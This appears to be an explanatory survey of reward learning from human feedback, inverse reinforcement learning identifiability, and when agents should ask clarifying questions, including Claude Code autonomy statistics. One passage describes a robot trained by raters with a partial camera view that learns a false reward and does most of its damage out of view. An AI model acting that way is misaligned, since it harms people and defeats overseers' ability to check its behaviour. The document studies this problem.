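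BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average across three real tasks and one simulated task. With the same amount of robot data, a method that did not weight corrections by their consistency reached 57.5%, and one without online corrections reached 42.1%. The largest gain was in hanging up a bag of snacks, where the original model never succeeded and BEE succeeded 85% of the time. A version of BEE that trained the policy directly on raw corrections did much worse on that task.

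An operator may correct a joint inconsistently because it is hard to control, even when its position matters to them. BEE relies on its reward to settle such cases, and in three of the four tasks an operator gave that reward by pressing a button when the robot succeeded. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the predicted spread is less reliable where there are few corrections.

Takeovers are even harder with humanoid robots because the operator wears motion-capture equipment and has to match the robot's pose before helping. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back at first. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, divides each run with a takeover into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation period, and the recovery. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and the end of the adaptation period carries a penalty of 500, the same as for a failed attempt. The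 larger penalty lowers the values of the actions that led to the takeover and of the operator's fumbling, but not of the recovery that follows.

The system uses this data to learn a *value function*, which predicts the return still to come from each situation. An ordinary average would mix good recoveries with bad ones, so ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted. For example, if two recoveries from the same position have returns of −100 and −300, their average is −200. If the training error counts nine times as much when the outcome is better than predicted, the estimate rises to −120. The policy then trains on all the actions, each labelled by whether it improved on the predicted value.

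In tests on wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, a version of DAgger that copied the operators' takeovers directly did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had. ROVE had the best average success rate of the methods tested, including the one behind the robot model π*0.6. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, its success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. Part of that rise may come from the extra data in each round, but the DAgger result shows that more human corrections can make a policy worse if it is trained to copy every movement.

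## What human evidence leaves undecided

More human evidence does not always identify the goal. Several goals may predict the same behaviour, so seeing more of that behaviour cannot distinguish them. The agent's model of how people's behaviour reflects their goals may also be wrong, in which case more evidence can make the agent more certain of the wrong goal.

### Two owners who take the same route

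Suppose the robot has narrowed w down to 3 or 10. With β = 1, an owner with w = 3 walks around the rug with probability 0.98, and an owner with w = 10 almost always does. If the robot starts at even odds, seeing the owner walk around once raises the probability of w = 10 only to 0.505. In this room the difference doesn't matter, because the robot should walk around either way. But suppose a new bookcase blocks that route, and the only detour takes 12 steps.

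| Route | Return if w = 3 | Return if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | −10 | −24 |
| Detour | −12 | −12 |

The robot should now cross if w = 3 and take the detour if w = 10. A needless detour would leave the owner worse off by 2, and an unwelcome crossing would leave the owner worse off by 12.

Watching the owner for longer could have helped the robot find out only if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. An owner who never makes one walks around every time under both values, so the odds never change. A Boltzmann-rational owner with w = 3 crosses about once in 56 trips, and one crossing would almost rule out w = 10, since an owner with w = 10 would cross about once in 66 million trips. But the robot needs to know β to draw that conclusion. With β = 0.22, an owner with w = 10 also walks around on 98% of trips. A robot that has to estimate both β and w cannot tell these two owners apart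 in the original room, however many trips it records.

### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how far this ambiguity goes for an expert of the maximum-entropy kind. They give the observer everything that unlimited demonstrations could supply, which is the exact probability of every action in every state and exact knowledge of how the environment works. Many reward functions still fit. If r is one of them, so is

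r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (average of Φ(s′) over the next states s′)

Φ, the *potential*, can assign any number to each state. γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards and equals 1 in the rug example. Changing a reward function in this way is called *potential shaping*. Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially the only way two reward functions can differ and still produce the same behaviour in a given environment, "regardless of how rich the data is".

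The formula subtracts Φ(s′) from the reward when the agent enters a state and adds the same amount back when the agent leaves. Over a whole trip these changes cancel, except at the start and the end, which all routes share. Suppose the owner does not mind the rug (w = 0), and let Φ be 5 on the rug and 0 elsewhere. Rolling onto the rug now lowers the reward by 5, and rolling off it raises the reward by 5. The four steps of the short route have rewards of −1, −6, −1 and +4, which add up to −4, as before. A reward function that seems to penalise the rug heavily therefore predicts the same behaviour as one that ignores it.

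Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. On a floor of 20 squares with 4 possible moves from each, there are 80 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four moves from a square must add up to 1, so behaviour gives only 3 independent numbers per square, or 60 in all. That leaves 20 numbers undetermined, one for each square, and these are the values of Φ.

The problem extends beyond small grids and demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, such as joint angles. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can also fit unlimited comparisons equally well. In a Bayesian method, the odds between two such reward functions stay at their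 prior value.

This ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the expert really is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy, all the reward functions that fit the expert's behavior rank policies in the same order.

A change in how actions work can break this agreement. Suppose the owner with w = 0 buys a shaggier rug, and the robot's wheels slip on three out of four attempts to leave it. Leaving now takes four attempts on average, so crossing takes an average of 7 steps and walking around is better. But the shaped reward function gives +4 for each attempt to leave, even when the wheels slip. The expected return is +8 for crossing and −6 for walking around, so the robot crosses. On the old rug, attempts to leave never failed, so the owner's behaviour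 could not show what a failed attempt should earn.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the effects of actions change at all, however slightly, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can differ in the new environment as much as a reward function and its exact opposite.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, whose price is known. Kang proves that such an *anchor action* is enough to recover the whole reward function. If the assumed reward is wrong, the error acts like a potential. It doesn't affect predictions in the original environment, but it may have a large effect on predictions elsewhere.

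### What a second environment adds

An expert's choices depend on both how much they like an action and how much they like where it leads, and behaviour in a single environment doesn't separate the two. Watching the same expert in an environment where actions lead somewhere else can separate them. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect choices in their setting. The environments can differ in where actions lead or in how strongly the expert discounts the future.

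*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple statement of exactly what *sufficiently different* means. The reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same new reward function. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments are only just different enough, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

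A deadline can replace a second environment as a way to identify the reward, because people act differently as time runs out. This works if the reward does not change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the expert's possible routes are varied enough. Cao and colleagues' proof also shows an exception. On a floor of black and white tiles where every move changes colour, adding 5 to the reward of each black tile and subtracting 5 from each white one would not change the expert's behaviour. If the expert can also stand still at the starting point, the observer can identify the reward from a long enough task.

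In the rug example only w is unknown, so the owner's choices in a few rooms quickly narrow its possible values. The owner in the table has w = 3 and always takes the better route.

| Steps in the way around | Owner's choice | What it implies | Values of w still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Around | w ≥ 1 | 1 or more |
| 12 | Over the rug | w ≤ 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 9 | Around | w ≥ 2.5 | 2.5 to 4 |

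The crossing in the 12-step room rules out w = 10, which a thousand more walks in the original room would not have done.

Larian and colleagues turned this idea into a teaching method. Their algorithm first picks the environments that together constrain the reward most, then picks informative demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or stops within them. They tested it on sets of 50 small grid worlds that had the same reward function but different layouts, holding back 10 of each set. In the held-out worlds, agents taught this way had zero regret with every kind of feedback, and agents taught with the same number of randomly chosen queries did worse each time. When the algorithm taught by demonstration, it used only 4.3 worlds on average. However, the teacher in these tests knows the true reward function and never makes a mistake. An owner may not know which rooms would reveal w.

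The best kind of feedback depended on how much there was. With five queries in a single world, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, because each one implies that the chosen route is better than many others. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest range, because people can also rank two poor routes. In the original rug room, for instance, the owner could compare crossing the rug with a wandering 12-step route that avoids it. Both are worse than the 6-step way around, so a perfect demonstrator would never take either, but the owner's choice between them would distinguish w = 3 from w = 10.

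### Separating what people want from how they go wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how people's choices depend on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens if the observer has to learn that as well. They explain behaviour by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. Any reward function at all can then explain any behaviour, because some planner turns the one into the other. Here are four explanations of an owner who walks around the rug:

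| Explanation | What the owner wants | How the owner chooses | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To save steps and spare the rug (w = 3) | Takes the best route | Walk around |
| Reversed | The exact opposite | Takes the worst route | Cross |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
| Greedy | To perform each action for its own sake | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the owner |

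Each of these can match the owner's behaviour in every possible room, so watching the owner in a second room doesn't help tell them apart. Whatever policy the robot adopts, its regret will be at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Their argument runs as follows:

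1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. The indifferent and greedy explanations need only a few lines on top of the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit.
3. The reversed explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple.
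4. The sensible explanation has to state exactly how the person goes wrong, which takes many more lines.

In an experiment that illustrates the last step, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the indifferent and greedy explanations, and would give no reason to choose between the sensible explanation and its opposite.

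The claims about the indifferent, greedy and reversed explanations have been proved for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person from one occasion to the next.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Even the modest assumption that owners choose better routes more often than worse ones lets the robot rule out the reversed explanation immediately. This assumption fails for people who make the same mistake nearly every time, but it is far weaker than assuming that people never make mistakes.

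Another reply is to collect different evidence, for example by asking the owner. This helps only if the robot assumes that people mostly mean what they say, which few would dispute. The robot needs that assumption because speech is also behaviour, and an owner who always says the opposite of what they mean would fit the reversed explanation perfectly. Researchers can also set people a known goal and observe their mistakes, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β, but they have to assume that people make similar mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Learning a richer human model is harder. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the human model and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

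### Which errors in the human model do little harm

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would matter less if a roughly correct human model were good enough. Skalse and Abate work out when it is, assuming unlimited data. If the agent assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, it can have the wrong value for β, which sets how random their choices are, and still rank every policy correctly. No other error leaves the whole ranking correct. The same is true of the maximum-entropy model. If the agent assumes that people always act optimally, no error in its model leaves the whole ranking correct.

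A wrong β is harmless if the robot is free to estimate both costs, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same number. Suppose the owner has w = 3 and β = 0.2, but the robot assumes β = 1. The robot can then estimate a cost of 0.2 for an ordinary step and an extra 0.6 for a step on the rug. The ratio is still 3, so it plans the right routes. But if its designers have fixed the cost of a step at 1, the whole error ends up in its estimate of w. The robot would infer w = 1.4 from the original room and w = 3.8 from the 12-step room. Estimates that differ from room to room are a sign of a wrong human model.

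An agent that needs only the best policy, not a full ranking of policies, can tolerate more error in its model of the person. The Boltzmann model then works for anyone whose most frequent action in each state is also the best one, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. This guarantee is of limited use because it covers only the original environment, where the agent could do equally well by copying the person's most frequent actions.

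Errors about the environment or the discount factor are much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that however small such an error is, the learned reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. Potential shaping explains why. If the person's discount factor is 0.99 but the agent assumes 0.98, the added and subtracted amounts of Φ no longer cancel exactly, leaving a remainder of 1% of Φ at each step. This remainder can be large because Φ can be any size. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the remainder is 10, more than the total penalty for walking around the rug. People may not have a fixed discount factor, since many psychological studies suggest that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

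*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences in the real world, but its results describe worst cases over every possible reward function. If the robot has only w to estimate and assumes that the way around takes 7 steps instead of 6, it infers from the owner's walk that w is at least 1.5 instead of at least 1. The error is small because a single number leaves no room for a large potential. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny disturbance in the observed behaviour can mislead the agent completely, but their proof relies on people being almost indifferent between all outcomes, which they consider unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models of humans can cause large errors but that better models reduce them.

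### Experts who fall short by a known amount

If an observer wrongly assumes that several people are all experts, their demonstrations may contradict each other. Suppose the owner walks around the rug and a hurried guest drives the robot across it. If both chose the best route, w would have to be at least 1 and at most 1. Fitting a model that allows for random human error to everyone's choices avoids the contradiction, but it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including common mistakes.

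Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best return. Each person then supplies a constraint:

best possible return under r − this person's return under r ≤ ε

ε is the declared limit for that person. The method keeps every reward function r that satisfies all the constraints. If the guest loses at most 5 by crossing, then 2w − 2 ≤ 5, so w ≤ 3.5. Together with the owner's walk, this leaves values from 1 to 3.5 and rules out w = 10. The guest's mistake gives information that perfect demonstrations in the same room could not, because it shows how bad crossing can be at most.

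Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible reward functions. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can shrink to rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to that policy. The researchers also construct cases in which maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators stay wrong by a fixed amount, while their own method's error approaches zero. A reward function that gives everything the same value always satisfies the constraints, so their method needs an extra rule to avoid choosing it.

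The results depend on the declared limits being true. If someone declares that the guest loses at most 3, the method concludes that w ≤ 2.5 and excludes the true value, w = 3, without warning. Other evidence may later reveal the mistake by leaving no value of w that satisfies every constraint.

### Goals with something missing

Suppose the robot's list of features omits a cat that sleeps on the rug every other day. The owner walks around the rug when the cat is there and crosses it otherwise, so the best fit is w = 1, where the two routes tie. The robot gives each route a probability of one half on every trip, even though anyone who noticed the cat could predict the owner's route almost perfectly.

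Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis covers cases like this, where no candidate reward function reproduces the expert's behaviour. They divide the error into two parts. One comes from limited data, and for rewards built from a fixed list of features it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The other is the misfit of the best candidate, which no amount of data reduces. In the cat example, this misfit is 1 bit per trip.

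A misfit that persists as the data accumulate therefore suggests a missing feature, though it could also mean that the owner is careless. The pattern of errors can help distinguish the two. A careless owner's surprising choices would be scattered across days, but here the owner walks around the rug only on days when the cat is present. The robot can detect this pattern only if it records the cat's presence.

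### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person who judges a recording can react only to what it shows. Suppose the owner has w = 3 and compares videos of the two routes, but the camera angle hides the rug. The owner sees a trip of 4 steps and one of 6, and with β = 1 prefers the shorter one 88% of the time. A robot that assumes the owner saw the rug interprets that choice as approval for crossing it. After one such choice, the robot's probability for w = 3 falls from 0.50 to 0.02, and with more answers its estimate settles on w = 0.

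This error would not cause poor predictions, because an owner with w = 0 who saw everything would also prefer the short route exactly 88% of the time. One sign of the error is that the same owner reverses the answer after watching a full recording, which shows that the earlier answers were based on what the video showed rather than on the whole trip. Another is that the trained robot does most of its damage out of the camera's view.

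If the robot knows what the camera showed, it can avoid learning something false by scoring each option as the owner saw it. It then counts no rug steps in either video, so the owner's answer is equally likely whether w is 0 or 3. The probability stays at 0.50, and the robot learns nothing about the rug.

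## Deciding what to ask and when

When the evidence doesn't settle what the goal is, an agent can ask a person. But every question takes some of their time, and many answers wouldn't change what the agent does. To choose its questions well, the agent has to estimate what it would learn from an answer and how much that would improve its actions.

### Two ways to score a question

*Expected information gain*, which Lindley proposed in 1956, measures how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty:

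information gain = uncertainty about the goal now − average uncertainty after the answer

The uncertainty is entropy, measured in bits. The agent does not know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability.

*Value of information*, which Howard described in 1966, measures how much an answer should improve the agent's decisions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it in this form:

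value of information = average over answers of the best expected return after the answer − best expected return now

Before the robot in the rug room has any evidence, crossing has an expected return of −7 and walking around has one of −6, so it walks around. Suppose the owner would always answer a question about w correctly. Half the time the robot would learn that w = 0 and cross for a return of −4, and half the time it would learn that w = 3 and walk around for −6. The average return would be −5, so the answer would raise the expected return by 1, which equals the penalty for one step.

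After the owner's walk, the robot gives w = 3 a probability of 0.89. It still plans to walk around, and there is now only an 11% chance that the owner's answer would change that plan, for a gain of 2. The expected value of the answer is 0.11 × 2 = 0.22, so the robot should ask only if the question's burden on the owner is less than that.

| What the robot is unsure about | Room | Information from a perfect answer | Value of a perfect answer |
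|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 or 3, even odds | Original | 1 bit | 1 |
| w = 0 or 3, after the owner's walk | Original | 0.49 bits | 0.22 |
| w = 3 or 10, even odds | Original | 1 bit | 0 |
| w = 3 or 10, even odds | Way around takes 12 steps | 1 bit | 1 |

Learning whether w is 3 or 10 removes one bit of uncertainty in both rooms, but it is useful only if the bookcase blocks the 6-step detour. Otherwise, the robot does the same thing whether w is 3 or 10.

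These values are for a single trip. If the robot will make the trip ten times, an answer after the owner's walk is worth 2.2, so asking a question with a penalty of 1 becomes worthwhile. The value of an answer therefore depends on how many future decisions the agent considers and whether it expects the room to change.

### Questions that bear on the decision

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the robot is unsure whether w is 3 or 10 and asks, "Would you rather I crossed the rug or took a 12-step detour?" With β = 1, an owner with w = 3 chooses the rug 88% of the time, while an owner with w = 10 almost never does. The answer gives 0.73 bits on average. Asking about the original 6-step route would give only 0.01 bits. If the bookcase is in place, the answer to the detour question is worth 0.88, a little less than a perfect answer. The robot can ask this question before the bookcase arrives,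 because the owner only has to imagine the detour.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that can move only four steps and collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. The robot can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple or some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every rating equally well would ask about all four.

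One method samples plausible reward functions and finds a good policy for each, which gives a set of policies the agent might choose. From these, it picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question that gives the most information about that difference. In simulations, it matched or beat earlier methods with significantly fewer questions.

Narrowing the questions in this way has drawbacks. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) discusses a related method that picks questions by the largest possible regret. This method finds the best trajectory faster than one that tries to learn the whole reward function, but the agent must work out the best trajectory for any reward function, which may be impractical. Developers may also want to ask questions in one domain and use the answers in another. For instance, most people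 find it easier to compare two paragraphs than two scientific articles, so an answer about paragraphs may be useful for articles even if it doesn't change which paragraph the system would write.

### Comparisons that people can answer

*Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that designs its own comparisons. It generated pairs of trajectories that a simulated car could drive, choosing the pair expected to remove the most "volume" from the set of possible reward functions. In driving simulations, it learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them.

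Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal can favour questions nobody can answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but people can't tell those speeds apart.

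In fact, the highest possible score goes to a question with two identical options. To score a question, the method takes each possible answer and reduces the weight of every reward function according to how improbable it made that answer. When the options are identical, every reward function gives each answer a probability of one half, so all of them lose half their weight and the odds between them stay the same. Here are the scores for two questions in the rug room, with even odds on w = 0 and w = 3:

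| Question | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same trip shown twice | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Over the rug or around it | 0.495 | 0.66 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a more useful one before it finds this useless optimum. They recommend information gain instead, which they rewrite as a difference between two uncertainties:

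information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

When both trips are identical, the robot and the owner each have 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is zero. For the two routes in the rug room, the robot has 0.99 bits and the owner has 0.33, a difference of 0.66. So a good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the owner can easily give.

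Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also significantly preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The information-gain method relies on the Boltzmann model to predict which questions people will find easy, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that it is only as good as that model.

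They also have the robot subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when even the best question scores below zero. This limits the number of questions, but someone has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a person's time. A robot in the original rug room could still spend that minute finding out whether w is 3 or 10.

A follow-up question can make each comparison more informative. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also asked people which feature had most influenced their choice. An owner who picks the way around might add that the rug was the reason. In a laboratory study of driving styles, people preferred the results of this method to those of comparisons alone and said that training the robot was a better experience.

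### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

An agent can also choose which kind of feedback to request, such as a comparison, a demonstration or a correction. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies a robot that has to learn which of its actions cause harmful side effects. In the paper's example, breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. If the person only approves or disapproves of each action, the robot learns that both are unacceptable but not which is worse. The robot can find out by also asking how severe each one is, but answering takes the person more effort.

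Their robot groups similar situations together and asks most often about the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. It then picks a format for its question by weighing how much it has learned from that format before, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to reply. It also somewhat favors formats it has rarely tried. The method requires the effort and the chance of a reply to be known in advance, and it assumes that any reply is immediate and correct.

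There may be no single best type of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared how well agents learned from ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features and comparisons of features in ten simulated environments. The two types of feedback about features generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best for a simulated swimming robot. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, with 10,000 examples of each type, so the study does not measure how hard each type would be for people to provide.

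### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

A language-model agent can draft almost any question, so it can't score them all. It also has to decide whether to ask at all. *REVOIR*, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, estimates the value of asking from a few simulated conversations. It treats the task as an assistance game, a model in which the user and the agent share one reward function that only the user knows at the start. At each turn, the agent does the following:

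1. It proposes candidate intents, meaning possible versions of what the user wants, and rates how well each fits the conversation. It scales the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
2. It drafts several questions and simulates how a user with each candidate intent would answer them.
3. After each simulated answer, it updates the weights, drafts an action and scores that action against the candidate intents.
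4. It averages these scores and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer. The result is the value of asking.
5. It scores the best action it could take now and subtracts the cost of that action. If the user can correct it afterwards, it adds what it expects to gain from a correction, less the cost of making one. The result is the value of acting.
6. It asks if the value of asking is higher, and otherwise acts.

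Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the reward the agent expects after getting an answer, so the gain from asking is that value minus the value of acting without asking.

The fifth step can change the decision. Suppose the robot has seen the owner's walk and gives w = 3 a probability of 0.89. Suppose also that answering a question or making a correction carries a penalty of 0.2 for the owner.

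| What the robot does | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Walks around without a word | −6 |
| Asks, then takes the better route | −5.98 |
| Announces that it will walk around, and crosses if the owner objects | −5.81 |

Announcing the plan is better than asking, which is slightly better than saying nothing. A question carries a penalty of 0.2 for the owner every time, while an announcement carries a penalty only in the 11% of cases where the robot has the wrong plan. This ranking assumes the owner is listening and objects in time. When a mistake would be irreversible, the robot can't rely on a later correction instead of asking.

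Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which each user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With examples of users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users who appeared in those examples and 56% for new users. A policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Without examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly matching the agent that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions. The competing methods did not account for the burden of asking questions, which may explain part of why they asked more.

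A second test isolates the difference between information gain and value of information. The agents answered ambiguous factual questions, and a language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1. One version of REVOIR was set up to maximise information gain instead of the quality of the answer, with the same limits on how many words the agent and the user could exchange cheaply. These are the results with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B:

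| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Vote among 20 sampled responses | 5.63 | 0.564 |

The differences in correctness were small, but at the largest budget the information-gain version asked more than three extra questions per conversation and still gave slightly worse answers. It kept asking as long as a question could reduce its uncertainty, even when the answer would not improve. The voting method scored highest, though it needed more computation than REVOIR.

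When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less help in total, even counting the corrections, while every other method needed more. Easy corrections can therefore make a question unnecessary, but only if the agent takes them into account.

Ordinary reasoning did not have this effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave several reasoning models a standard prompt that lets them think before each action, and varied the models' reasoning effort. At higher effort, the models asked very few questions, and their answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer instead of considering whether they had understood the request.

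All users in these experiments were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it makes a second question worth asking. Pranav M R and colleagues train the model on whole conversations instead of estimating each question's value separately.

One method starts from a detailed description of an image, removes some of the details and has the model question a simulated user who knows the full description. The reward is the share of missing details that the model recovers. If someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the model could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. The table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, and the model has to learn to predict which details matter more. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference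 image significantly better, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that a questioning policy learned from simulated users can work with real ones, at least for images.

### Clarifying questions in software work

Coding agents sometimes ask too few questions and sometimes too many. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks about the differences between them, which produces many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* keeps only the questions whose answers would change what the program does. With all four agents tested, it was better than the competing methods at balancing asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones.

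An agent that asks many questions may not ask them at the right times. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it correctly judged whether clarification was needed 83.95% of the time. Some other methods asked about vague instructions just as often but had much lower accuracy.

In theory, if asking takes no time or effort, an answer can't make an ideal agent worse off, because the agent could ignore it. Language models are less reliable at ignoring information. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 software tasks with missing information, reports that extra questions can add irrelevant or unusable material to the model's context, cancelling out their benefit. Users also don't know the answers to some questions.

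The timing of questions also matters. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before coding with agents that could also ask while they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first and 7 only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the numbers were 29 and 3. This is surprising, since an agent that can keep asking has more options. Current agents may have trouble fitting a late answer into code they have already written. *SWE-Clar* recommends that they explicitly update their plans and checks when an answer changes an assumption.

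When several tasks depend on the same person, a question about one takes attention that the person may need for another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this case. Searching for the missing information takes the agent's time but leaves the person free to help elsewhere, while asking lets the agent do other work while it waits for a reply. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so asking may become worthwhile later even if it was not at first.

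### When Claude Code stops to ask

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had a model classify about 500,000 real interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
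|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical details Claude lacked or put it right | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
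| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops concern the goal. A vague request leaves the goal uncertain, and a choice between approaches often does too. Other stops concern missing facts about the world, such as a password.

Anthropic suggests that Claude can partly judge its own uncertainty, because it asks more questions on harder tasks. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, may ask unnecessary questions, and may be influenced by product features such as a mode for planning before coding. The data cover one product, used mostly for software, in late 2025 and early 2026.

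Users changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They relied more on correcting Claude and less on being asked for approval, which makes sense if corrections take little effort.

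Requests for permission are a different kind of question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from August, reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and 86% approved it. These figures suggest that an approval raises the odds that a command is safe by a factor of only about 1.1. The estimate is rough because the two groups differed and some of the commands that users approved may have been unsafe.

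More approval requests seemed to make people less careful. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. One drawback of asking a question is therefore that people may answer the next one less carefully. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for many users, in place of approval for each action. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

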